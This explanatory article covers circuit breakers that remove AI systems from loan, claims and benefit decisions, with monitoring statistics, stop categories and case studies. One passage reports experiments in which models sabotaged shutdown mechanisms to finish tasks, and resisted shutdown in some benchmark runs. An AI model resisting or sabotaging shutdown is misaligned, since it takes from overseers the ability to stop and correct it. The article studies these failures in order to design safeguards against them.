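# Circuit Breakers for AI Decision Systems: Emergency Removal, Held Applications and Commitments Kept by Hand

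## What a circuit breaker for automated decisions is

A circuit breaker for automated decisions is a prepared mechanism that removes an AI system from an institution's decisions on people's applications, sends the system's work elsewhere, and sets the terms for its return. Banks use AI systems to approve and refuse loans, insurers use them to settle claims, and benefit agencies use them to grant or stop payments, often with no person reviewing the case before the applicant gets an answer. When one of these systems goes wrong, the institution may have to remove it quickly while applications keep arriving, and the institution must still keep the promises it has already made.

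The name comes from the switch in a household electrical panel that cuts the current when a circuit overloads and that anyone can switch back on. The comparison is only partly useful, because a house is safe without power, but a lender that switches off its AI may leave several hundred people a day without the answer they expected.

### The decision path and the cases in it

A hypothetical lender receives 1,200 loan applications a day, and an AI decides all of them. The lender also employs 40 underwriters, who are trained to judge applications themselves. Each can properly decide 12 applications a day by hand, so the team can decide 480. This is the lender's manual capacity, and it covers 40% of the applications received.

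An application passes through five steps:

1. Intake: software accepts the form, gives it a number and a date, and fetches the applicant's credit report and income records.
2. Scoring: the AI model turns those data into a number, such as the estimated chance that the applicant will not repay.
3. Decision: a rule compares the number with a cut-off and produces an approval, with an amount and a rate, or a refusal.
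4. Notice: software writes to the applicant.
5. Execution: software draws up the contract, pays out the money and starts the repayment schedule.

This chain is the automated decision path, and the model is one step in it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a 2025 conference on AI safety, makes the same distinction in its glossary. It defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components into something people can use.

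If the lender switches off only the model, the other four steps keep running. Intake continues to accept applications and tell people when to expect an answer. With no score available, the decision rule does whatever it was programmed to do, which might be to wait, refuse the application or reuse an old score. Refusal letters queued overnight still go out in the morning, and payments on yesterday's approvals go out on schedule.

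In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) explains that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model and holds the accounts and passwords. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. But a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop requires closing each of these in turn.

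At the moment of removal the lender's cases fall into three groups, and it owes something different to each.

Pending applications are those that have arrived but have no decision yet. Some came in a minute ago, and others have waited a week for a missing payslip. The underwriters can decide 480 of the 1,200 applications that arrive each day, so the queue grows by 720 every day the AI is out. After five days, 3,600 applications are waiting, which would take the entire team seven and a half days to clear even if nobody else applied.

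Commitments are obligations that existed before the suspension and still hold after the AI is switched off. For a lender, these include signed contracts on which it has not yet paid and approved loans that customers have not yet taken up. At a benefit agency, the typical commitment is a monthly payment to someone who already qualifies.

The remaining group is the decisions the system made between the start of the fault and the time it was removed. Reviewing these decisions is called the look-back. The people affected usually don't know anything is wrong, and each day the fault goes unnoticed adds another 1,200 of them.

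The groups overlap, which causes problems. If the faulty AI approved a loan yesterday and the borrower signed this morning, the loan is both a commitment and a suspect decision. The lender may be bound by a contract that a sound system would never have offered.

### From house wiring to software

Thomas Edison described an early circuit breaker in an 1879 patent application, although his commercial power system used fuses, as Electrical Review's *How the circuit breaker has evolved since 1924* notes. A fuse protects a circuit once, and then somebody has to replace it. According to ABB's *100 years of innovation*, the German inventor Hugo Stotz received the patent for the first resettable miniature breaker in 1924. Later users of the idea kept the ability to reset, so that they could interrupt something and then use it again.

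Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* reports that the Dow Jones index lost almost 23% in one session. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the current American rules. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., trading halts for at least 15 minutes. A 20% fall halts it for the rest of the day. Evidence on whether such halts calm a market bears on the choice of trigger, but the exchange's treatment of orders waiting when a halt begins is more useful for defining a circuit breaker.

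The New York exchange has written rules for orders caught in a halt. For shares it lists, it keeps unexecuted market orders on its book, continues to accept orders that can take part in a reopening auction, and lets traders change or withdraw their orders. It cancels hidden orders that cannot take part. Trading then resumes through the auction, which sets a new price. Traders can therefore find out in advance what will happen to their orders in a halt, and loan applicants ought to be able to find out what will happen to their applications if an automated decision system is stopped.

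The version software engineers know comes from Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*. O'Reilly's *Circuit Breaker*, the opening of Nygard's chapter, begins with the early days of house wiring, when people plugged in too many appliances and the wires got hot enough to burn the house down. Software faces a similar danger when a program calls another over a network and gets no reply. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes how callers pile up waiting for the unresponsive program, each tying up memory and connections, until they fail too and the problem spreads.

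A circuit breaker is a small piece of code that sits between a caller and a service and is always in one of three states: closed, open or half-open. The names follow electrical usage, in which current flows only when a circuit is closed.

- Closed: requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures. In Fowler's sample code a call that takes longer than a hundredth of a second is a failure, a success sets the count back to zero, and a count of five opens the breaker. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* counts failures within a set period instead, so that an occasional fault does no harm.
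- Open: every request fails at once, without the call being attempted, and a timer runs. Microsoft suggests a few seconds at first, lengthening to minutes if the fault persists.
- Half-open: when the timer runs out, the breaker lets a limited number of requests through as a trial. After a set number of successes in a row it closes. One failure opens it again and restarts the timer.

Both Fowler and Microsoft also want staff to be able to trip the breaker or reset it by hand.

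### What the software pattern lacks

Suppose the lender puts this code in front of its scoring model, and one night the model's server crashes. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, one comes in every 72 seconds, so the breaker opens after five straight failures, in less than six minutes. That works well, but the settings have to suit the traffic. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which draws on 150 incidents in working AI systems, uses a threshold of five failures in 30 seconds. The lender's calls are too far apart to reach that threshold, even if every one failed.

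Now suppose the server is fine, but a supplier of income data starts sending monthly figures in a field that used to hold annual ones. The model receives a twelfth of each applicant's real income. It still returns a well-formed score in the usual time, and the lender refuses nearly everyone. The breaker records 1,200 successes a day and stays closed.

Silent degradation occurs when a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services built on large language models, says monitoring misses this because of how engineers define success. Standard tools count a reply from a web service as a success if it arrives quickly enough with the status code "200 OK", whatever the reply contains. *Compound AI System Reliability* finds that most AI failures take this form and concludes that a breaker for AI must monitor the quality of the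 output. In its tests with deliberately introduced faults, checkpoints between components caught 73% of the silent failures that would otherwise have reached users.

The lender should not count on 73%. Those checkpoints test whether retrieved documents are relevant and whether generated text agrees with them. A credit score has no source text to check it against, and the best evidence of its quality, whether the borrower repays, arrives months later.

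The pattern also doesn't address people who are waiting. Its caller is a program, which gets an error message when the breaker is open. Fowler says the caller must then work out what to do, and suggests queuing a credit card authorization or displaying slightly outdated data. According to Microsoft, the open breaker can also return a default value, or record each request in a journal and replay it once the service is back.

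Both of Microsoft's options cause problems when the request is a loan application. A default value becomes a decision, so if the value is "refuse", the lender turns away 1,200 people a day without assessing any of them. A journal is better because it preserves the application, but an application replayed after two weeks carries a two-week-old credit report, and by then the lender may have missed its deadline to answer. Microsoft advises against using the pattern as a substitute for handling exceptions in a program's business logic, which here includes the lender's obligations to its applicants.

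The half-open state has a similar weakness. A trial request shows immediately whether a crashed server is back, but when the fault is that a model misjudges people, the request shows only that the model still replies. It also tests the model on a real applicant.

### The definition

A more exact account of what happens when an institution turns an AI's output away comes from *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a formal framework for the use of AI in safety-critical work. It describes a gate, which is a rule that admits or rejects each output *o* that the AI produces for an input *i*. What leaves the process is then

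> released output for *i* = *o*, if the gate admits *o*; *F*(*i*), if it does not,

where *F* is the fallback, for instance a member of staff who does the work by hand. The framework adds a warning: *F*(*i*) may be empty. Rejecting the AI's output sends the case to the fallback, and it does not follow that the fallback produces anything, or that what it produces is correct.

On the lender's first day without its AI, the gate admits nothing. The fallback, *F*, gives a decision for 480 applicants and none for the other 720. A definition that ended with "and the cases go to the fallback" would therefore miss most of the people affected. Those 720 applicants need a hold, which means the lender keeps their applications open and undecided and preserves their data and their place in the queue.

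A circuit breaker is a mechanism, prepared in advance, that disconnects the AI at a chosen place in the decision path when a defined condition is met. It sends every affected case either to a fallback or into a hold, and sets terms for the AI's return. The condition is called the trigger, the place is called the cut point, and activating the breaker is called tripping it. A false trip is an activation when the system was sound, which makes 720 people a day wait unnecessarily.

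"Prepared in advance" matters more than it may seem to. If an engineer finds the income error at midnight and deletes the model's password, the AI stops making decisions. But the lender still hasn't used a circuit breaker, because nobody has told the underwriters, the form on the website still promises an answer in ten minutes, and no one knows who may put the password back.

*Assured autonomy* (2025), which approaches AI from operations research, describes the preparation as a loop of signal, trigger, action and authority. The actions are graded. When a measurement crosses a hard limit, the system's range of permitted actions shrinks. If the breach persists, a more conservative policy takes over, and if the high risk lasts, nothing goes ahead without a person's authorization. Every escalation leaves a record of the state, trigger, action and reason. The lender's breaker can have grades too.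 It might first lower the largest loan that the AI may approve and remove the AI only if the fault continues, although only the removal counts as a trip under the definition.

### Kill switches, rollbacks, overrides and retirements

People often use "kill switch" and "circuit breaker" for the same thing. TechTarget, a trade publication, treats the breaker as one type of kill switch that can stop just the part that malfunctions, whereas a hard stop ends the whole AI agent, cutting its connections and revoking its keys. That is a fair distinction for engineers, but what happens after the stop matters more to an institution that decides applications. Besides stopping the AI, as a kill switch does, a circuit breaker has to provide for the applications that keep arriving, another 1,200 of them the next day.

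Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" for a related reason, because it suggests a mechanical device with two positions and hides the questions that are difficult in practice, such as who may use it, on what evidence, and who is responsible for a stop that comes too late or should not have happened. Legislators have begun to write duties to stop a system, and these belong to the question of authority.

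The most similar design pattern in the engineering literature is the *AI Mode Switcher* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It lets users or operators turn the AI component on and off while the wider system runs. A human expert can approve or override the AI's decisions before the system carries them out, and a fallback mechanism can return the system to its state before a decision took effect. A guard keeps the AI off outside the conditions its designers intended. People can also report complaints and near misses through a feedback channel.

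That comes close to a breaker, but CSIRO's examples show where it falls short. They are Tesla's driver assistance, Waymo cars with safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus with a staff member in the seat. In each, a person is already on board and can take over the entire job the moment the AI goes off. The lender has enough people to do only two-fifths of the job. CSIRO does list as a drawback that performance comes to depend on the quality of the non-AI components. That drawback is minor in a car with an alert driver, but it is most of the problem at the lender.

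A rollback restores an earlier version of the model or the data. It can serve as a fallback after the breaker trips, and may be the best one available when a recent update caused the fault. It would not have helped with the income data, because the previous model would have read the same monthly figures from the same field and refused the same people. Rolling back the model also doesn't correct the wrong decisions already made.

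An override changes the outcome of one case. If an underwriter finds a refusal absurd and approves the loan, the AI still goes on to the next applicant. A sudden run of overrides is good evidence that something is wrong, so it could be used to trigger a circuit breaker, but the overrides themselves don't remove the AI.

A circuit breaker has to work on a date the lender did not plan. In a planned retirement, the lender also stops using its AI to make decisions, but it chooses the date, clears the queue beforehand, trains or hires the staff it will need, and does not expect to use the system again.

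### How abruptly to stop

Standards for industrial machines define three categories of stop, which Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains with everyday examples. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, like pulling a plug, and the machine coasts to a stop. A category 1 stop uses power to brake the machine and cuts the power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under power but leaves the power on afterward, as at the end of a normal production run.

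Cutting the power instantly is sometimes the worst way to stop a machine. Without power, a heavy flywheel may keep spinning dangerously for a long time, whereas a powered brake would stop it quickly.

In a category 0 stop, the lender revokes all the system's credentials at 2:07 in the afternoon, and whatever was in progress stays as it was. One applicant has an approval letter but no saved contract, and another has a score but no decision. Payments already scheduled still go out. In a category 1 stop, the lender first blocks entry to the scoring step, then completes or reverses each half-finished transaction, and only then revokes the credentials. In the meantime, the credentials stay active only for completing or reversing those transactions, and the faulty model must not decide the last few cases.

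Category 2 corresponds to diverting decisions while leaving the model connected, perhaps still producing unused scores, so that engineers can study the fault. The machine standards forbid category 2 for an emergency stop because the machine could start again without any further step. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and someone must reset it by hand before the machine can restart.

If the lender's breaker is just a setting in the routing software that any engineer can switch back, the lender has built a category 2 stop. Keeping the model running for diagnosis can be sensible, but the rule means that something else must then prevent it from returning to live decisions.

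Machine safety and the software pattern also differ on manual reset. Nygard's breaker tries the service again when its timer runs out and closes by itself if the service responds. Fowler remarks that resetting by hand is reasonable for the breakers in a building, but that software can test for recovery on its own. He is right about a crashed server, but the machine builders' rule of manual reset is the safer default for a system that decides about people, because a reply from the model doesn't show that the fault has gone. The restart procedure covers what an institution should check before it puts the AI back.

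Perez instead sorts stops into four paradigms by the kind of difficulty they present. For each, he asks what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies the interruption, and whose knowledge counts.

An escalator's emergency stop button is the simple case. The hazard is visible, the button is marked, anyone present may press it, and pressing it is generally safe. Even so, people may not press it in time. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later.

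A process plant, such as a refinery, holds material under heat and pressure, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Qualified operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. On a railway, stopping one train affects others. A passenger may pull the alarm, but the driver has to respond, and controllers have to deal with the trains behind. The fourth paradigm is agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator each control part of such a system, so halting it in one place may leave it running in another. The system may also work against the halt.

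Stopping a lender's automated decisions is like stopping a process plant, because the order of the steps matters, and like stopping a railway, because other people's arrangements depend on the decisions. A delayed mortgage payout holds up the seller, who was about to buy another house. A big red button suits an escalator better than a lender, because passers-by can see when an escalator needs to be stopped but can't see that a credit score is wrong.

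The agentic paradigm applies if the lender has installed an agent that fetches documents, writes to applicants and starts payments with its own credentials. It does not apply to a model that only returns a number, which has no means of resisting a shutdown. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resistance to shutdown appeared at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour tested. He concludes that such behaviour is possible but has not been shown to be common. He advises that the stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, which holds at either rate. For the lender, that means keeping the routing between AI and staff in a program the agent cannot access.

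### Two hard cases

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern and that to comply the company had to disable both models "abruptly" for every customer. Its other models were unaffected. The Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) says developers learned that new sessions in Anthropic's own products would run on another model, open Fable 5 sessions would end in an error, and requests from customers' software would fail. By 9:59 that evening, according to AI Central's *Grounded*, such requests were returning "404" errors that pointed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

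Suppose the lender's path had depended on one of the withdrawn models. (Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so no careful lender would have been using it on live loans yet, but established models can be withdrawn too.) The AI would be out of the path for a clear reason, but the lender would have done nothing. Would that count as a circuit breaker tripping?

Anthropic, the provider, used what amounts to a kill switch, which is not a circuit breaker under the definition. Its order covered access to two models, not loan applications, so it could not redirect or hold them. Whether the lender, as deployer, has a breaker depends on what its own software does with the first error message. The plain software pattern works best in a case like this, because a 404 error is the sort of failure it counts. To have a breaker, the lender must have named the loss of its provider as a trigger and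 decided beforehand where the applications go.

The option given in the error message is to send everything to Opus 4.8. This would be a proper fallback if the lender had tested that model on its own loans. Without that testing, after an automatic redirect, a model nobody had checked for this purpose would decide 1,200 applications a day while every technical indicator showed normal service.

At most 4 hours and 38 minutes passed between the order and the errors, and in that time the lender would have received some 230 applications. Perez records that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, so it was unavailable for eighteen full days. With only people deciding applications, the lender would have accumulated 12,960 undecided ones even if all its underwriters worked every day. That is 27 days of work for the underwriters. The lender would not have needed to review past decisions, though, because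 the government was concerned about a method of getting around the model's safeguards, which had no bearing on how well the model judged borrowers.

The other hard case is a system that sends staff only the cases it is unsure about. This design is common, and *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends that when an automated evaluation scores an output below a set level of confidence, a person review it before anyone acts on it. If the lender adopts this and the AI refers 10% of applications, staff receive 120 files a day, a full day's work for ten underwriters. Each referral looks like a breaker tripping, because work moves from the AI to people on a defined condition.

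Referring cases to underwriters when the AI's confidence is low is closer to the gate described earlier. The AI still decides the other 1,080 cases, and its own confidence determines which ones it refers. That arrangement fails when the AI is wrong but confident. In the income data example, an applicant who appears to earn a twelfth of their salary looks like an obvious refusal, so the AI would probably refer fewer cases than before.

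A different fault might produce uncertain results for half of all applications. The AI would then refer 600 a day to a team that can decide 480. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load that reviewers can sustain, beyond which the system must slow down, pause its less important work or bring in more reviewers. Such a limit is a step towards a circuit breaker. The lender has a breaker if it rules that above 480 referrals a day the AI stops deciding altogether, the excess applications are held, and the AI returns only on stated terms. The everyday referral route then becomes the breaker's fallback.

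A breaker can also cover part of the path. The lender might remove the AI from applications by self-employed people, whose income records have gone wrong, and let it keep deciding the rest. This still meets the definition of a breaker for that class of applications. Exchanges can likewise pause a single share as well as halt the whole market. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide on the US government's site for investors, describes a five-minute pause for a share whose price has stayed at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds. Microsoft favours small breakers where faults are separate, because one breaker across several independent parts may block the healthy ones and keep trying the broken one. If self-employed applicants make up a fifth of the lender's intake, the partial trip sends 240 files a day to the underwriters, who can decide all of them. But the lender has to know that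 the fault is confined to that class, and the AI's confidence in the remaining 960 cases is poor evidence of that.

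## What should trip the breaker

An institution may have reason to stop using an AI to make decisions if the system is unavailable, its decisions are wrong, people outside the institution report harm, or an authority orders a stop.

Unavailability and official orders are fairly easy to recognize. When the lender's scoring model returns errors or nothing at all, a count of failures settles the matter within minutes. When a court or regulator orders a stop, the lender has to confirm that the order is genuine and work out which applications it covers, but it doesn't need statistics. (Who may give such an order is a separate question.)

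Reports of harm need more judgment. Suppose a debt charity writes that the lender has refused ten nurses with steady pay. That could be the first sign of a fault every internal monitor has missed, or it could be ten sound refusals. An underwriter can reassess the ten applications from the original documents in less than a day. A report from outside should therefore start a check with a deadline, and the result should determine whether the breaker trips. A rule that trips the breaker after a fixed number of complaints would be worse, because anyone who learned the number could shut down the lender's AI with a few dozen emails.

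The hardest faults to catch are wrong decisions from a system that seems to be working.

### Why uptime monitoring misses wrong decisions

British financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption they can accept. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a tolerance measured in hours of outage misses silent degradation, because the service never goes down. In Shelby's example, a firm gradually moves into a new customer segment, and its credit model's scores fit those customers less and less well. Engineers call a similar problem in distributed systems "grey failure", where a component only partly fails. Shelby thinks AI makes this kind of failure normal.

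The cause may also be outside the firm. A provider can change the underlying model, so that the lender's decisions on Tuesday differ from Monday's even though its own engineers changed nothing.

Shelby wants firms to monitor the inputs and the calibration of the outputs, and to decide beforehand how much miscalibration counts as a failure of the service. A model is well calibrated if, among applicants to whom it gives a 5% chance of default, about 5% default. This is good advice, but a lender cannot observe the calibration of its loans in the week it makes them.

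### What to measure before the loans go bad

A borrower who never pays takes about three months to miss three monthly payments, and in 90 days the lender's AI decides another 108,000 applications. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they don't recognize. For a refused loan it never ends, because someone who never got the money can neither repay nor default. The monthly-income fault makes the lender refuse nearly everyone, so hardly any of its errors would show up in the repayment figures.

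The lender therefore needs substitutes for the outcome, and all of them have blind spots.

Input drift is a change in the applications themselves. Banks commonly measure it with the population stability index, which sorts applicants into groups and compares each group's current share *a* with its share *e* in a reference period:

> PSI = the sum, over all groups, of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

By convention, an index value above 0.2 means a significant shift, but this threshold can miss large changes. If the lender divides applicants into the self-employed and everyone else, the index reaches only 0.196 when the self-employed share doubles from 20% to 40%. Solozobov remarks that such thresholds have no theoretical basis or known error rates.

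Checking inputs would still be the best defence against the income fault, since recorded incomes would drop to a twelfth overnight. But it also raises alarms about harmless changes, such as an advertising campaign that brings in younger customers whom the model scores well. It cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If rents rise sharply, applicants with the same income and credit record as last year's may no longer be able to afford the repayments, yet their forms look the same. Solozobov tested input monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The combined monitor detected every shift that affected the inputs but, as theory predicts, none that changed only the relation between inputs and fraud.

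Some monitoring software estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. Solozobov objects that this works only while the model stays calibrated, so the estimate is usually too high when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

Known test cases are applications whose correct answers the lender has settled in advance. The lender runs them through the system every hour to catch a model update that changes the answers. They would miss the income fault if engineers inserted them at the scoring step, because the wrong figure enters earlier, at intake.

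The lender can also count how often staff overturn the AI when applicants appeal. This costs nothing extra, but people don't appeal against loans they should never have received, and many who are wrongly refused go elsewhere instead of appealing.

An audited sample avoids that bias. The lender picks decisions at random, and an underwriter decides each one again without seeing the AI's answer. The underwriter must check the original payslip, because one who reads the same wrong income figure will agree with the AI. If each audit takes as long as a normal decision, 200 a day occupy 17 of the 40 underwriters. Audits also measure agreement with underwriters, who may be as wrong as the model about the effect of higher rents. But they cover approvals as well as refusals and produce results within a day or so, which makes them the best general evidence for a trigger.

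### A running total of evidence

Suppose the lender audits 200 decisions a day. Underwriters normally overturn 2% of them (four a day), but a fault would raise that to 5% (ten a day). If the breaker tripped on any day with eight or more overturned decisions, chance alone would cause a false trip about every 20 days, and a real fault would take about 1.3 days to detect.

The lender can do better by carrying evidence over from one audit to the next. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for this in 1954, known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give it in a form that needs only the previous total and the latest result:

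> new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *z*)

The score *z* is the logarithm of how likely a result is under the fault divided by how likely it is normally. For the lender,

> *z* = ln(0.05/0.02) = +0.916 if the underwriter overturns the decision
> *z* = ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.031 if the underwriter upholds it

The breaker trips when the total passes a threshold *h*. On a typical day without the fault, with four decisions overturned and 196 upheld, the scores add up to about −2.4, so the total keeps returning to zero. On a typical day under the fault, they add up to about +3.3. Without the floor at zero, months of good results would push the total far below zero, and a new fault would have to reverse all of that before the total could approach *h*.

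Simple formulas give the average waiting times, counted in audits:

> to a false trip ≈ (e^*h* − *h* − 1) / 0.01214
> to detection ≈ (*h* − 1 + e^−*h*) / 0.01628

The first formula divides by the average amount one audit lowers the score when the system is sound, and the second by the average amount one audit raises it under the fault. With *h* = 5, the first gives about 11,700 audits, or 59 days, and the second about 246 audits, or 1.2 days.

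Both formulas assume that the total lands exactly on the threshold, but an overturned decision can carry it from 4.9 to 5.8. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) corrects the time to a false alarm for this overshoot. In a test case, the corrected formula gave 498 observations and simulation gave 500. The table also allows for overshoot in the lender's detection times.

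| Threshold | False trip, simple formula | False trip, corrected | Detection, simple formula | Detection, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | every 59 days | about every 80 days | 1.2 days | 1.3 days |
| 8 | every 3.4 years | about every 4.6 years | 2.2 days | 2.3 days |

These are averages, so even at one false trip every 3.4 years, the lender has roughly a one-in-four chance of a false trip in the first year.

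Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 delays detection by less than a day and makes false trips about 21 times rarer. In general, CUSUM's detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false trips grows exponentially. Wang and Xie cite proofs that no rule with equally rare false trips has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided that the rates before and after the change are known.

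Whether a day's delay is worth it depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the lender has one real fault a year and each false trip lasts a day. Compared with a threshold of 5, a threshold of 8 saves about 4,270 people a year from waiting because of a false trip. But the faulty AI makes about 1,100 more decisions before the breaker trips, and the fault makes about 33 of those wrong. The threshold of 5 is better only if one wrong decision does more harm than making about 130 people wait a day. That seems unlikely for most loans. It may be true for a benefit that pays for someone's food, though waiting for that benefit also does more harm.

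The result is less reliable than the table suggests because it depends on knowing the normal overturn rate. If underwriters really overturn 2.5% of sound decisions, a threshold of 8 gives a false trip about every 105 days by the simple formula's method, instead of every 3.4 years. The lender needs about 19,600 audits, or 98 days of auditing, to estimate a 2% rate to within 0.2 percentage points. A smaller fault than expected also takes longer to detect. If the overturn rate rises only to 3%, detection takes about a week with a threshold of 5 and about three weeks with a threshold of 8. As one remedy, Wang and Xie describe running several totals in parallel, each tuned to a different size of change.

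Hospitals already use this rule. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) applies it to patients who have a bad outcome within a set number of days, and adjusts the expected rate for each patient's risk. A lender should make the same adjustment, because underwriters will disagree more often about self-employed applicants, and a month with many of them shouldn't trip the breaker.

### Newer monitors for deployed models

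A CUSUM monitor that runs long enough is certain to give a false alarm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses "testing by betting" to limit the chance of ever giving one. In a simple version, the monitor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets at every audit that the error rate exceeds its limit. If the error rate is within its limit, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

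That is a stronger guarantee, but it can delay detection. If the lender always places the same bet, with stakes that match its CUSUM scores, the dollar shrinks to almost nothing during 100 sound days. If a fault then begins, the bet needs about 75 days of audits to win the money back. Restarting the bet avoids this delay, but every restart creates a new chance of a false alarm. The method is useful for a breaker with grades because it tests many candidate decision cut-offs at once and marks the ones that break the risk limit. The lender could then keep a stricter cut-off in use and withdraw a looser one.

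*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tries to reduce the number of audits by combining a few true labels with many synthetic ones. The lender could have a second model predict which of the day's 1,200 decisions an underwriter would overturn. If the model predicts 3% both overall and on the audited files, but underwriters overturned 5% of the audited files, the lender adds the two-point difference to the overall prediction and estimates 5%. Because the audits correct the predictions, poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they save few audits. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) warns that with few labels the margin of error is wide, so a breaker that trips when the upper limit of such an estimate is too high may start the fallback even when the true risk is safe.

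*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes monitors for trading and for fraud, and tests them on synthetic data. In the trading example, an AI chooses the size of each position. After period 300 it starts reacting six times as strongly to trading costs, while staying inside its position limit and possibly without losing money. The monitor measures how closely positions move with costs. It raises the alarm 55 periods after the change if it can only observe past costs and positions, and seven periods after it if it can also rerun the AI on altered costs with everything else held constant.

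The fraud example is closer to a lender's problem. A retrained model starts to wrongly treat membership of one customer segment, which stands in for a legally protected characteristic, as a sign of fraud. Wrongful refusals rise from 11% to 25% among legitimate customers in that segment and fall to 5% among everyone else. The overall refusal rate stays at 12.5% because the institution has reset the cut-off after retraining, as is usual. Monitoring that rate and total fraud losses raises no alarm in the next 200 batches of 1,000 transactions. The new monitor, which checks whether the model's errors are near misses or confident mistakes, raises the alarm after 13 batches.

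The lender's audit has the same weakness if it uses one total for everyone, because a fall in overturned decisions for one group can offset a rise for another. Separate totals for each group would help, but they would also cause more false trips.

The fraud monitor needs true outcomes, which arrive weeks later when customers dispute payments. Until then, Aldridge and Krawciw rely on a kill switch that measures the model's "inner confidence", for example how far a transaction lies from the data the institution used to validate the model. They avoid the model's reported fraud score because criminals can send varied transactions until they learn what gets through.

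The two systems also respond differently when the switch fires. The trading system stops taking new positions, which Aldridge and Krawciw regard as cheap and neutral. The fraud system has no neutral option, because declining every doubtful payment harms honest customers and approving every one lets fraud through. It therefore holds the payment and sends it to a person. Loan and benefit systems have no neutral option either, so a trigger that fires too easily harms applicants even if the lender never refuses anyone by default.

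### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because an automated system sent unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details.

Knight had put new code on its order router in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the old function began splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them out. The count that had once stopped it when an order was complete no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy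 and owing $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell.

Knight had plenty of evidence. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so viewers had to remember them.

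Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those as well.

So Knight had a measurement and a limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that would stop trading. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. Knight's owner merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

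### When people can see the threshold

Knight's loss is a strong argument for a fixed limit that automatically stops the system. Stock exchanges set and publish such limits, but this went badly in China.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the circuit breaker that China's stock market introduced in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits, taking only seven minutes after the halt to fall from the first to the second. On January 7 it reached both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

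Economists use the term "magnet effect" for the idea that a price limit attracts the price. In the paper's model, some investors are optimistic and have borrowed to buy shares. They cannot sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so they reduce their holdings beforehand. The price then has to fall far enough for more pessimistic investors to buy, which brings the limit closer and makes the next seller more anxious. Price records from before the breaker existed will therefore understate how often it trips, so a limit based on them will be too tight.

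Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) support the model with market data in the published version. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT Sloan article by Vereckey, reports that they used trades in American share-index futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market came closer to a limit, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. This is better evidence than the two mornings when trading halted in China, because it doesn't depend on the few days when a breaker tripped.

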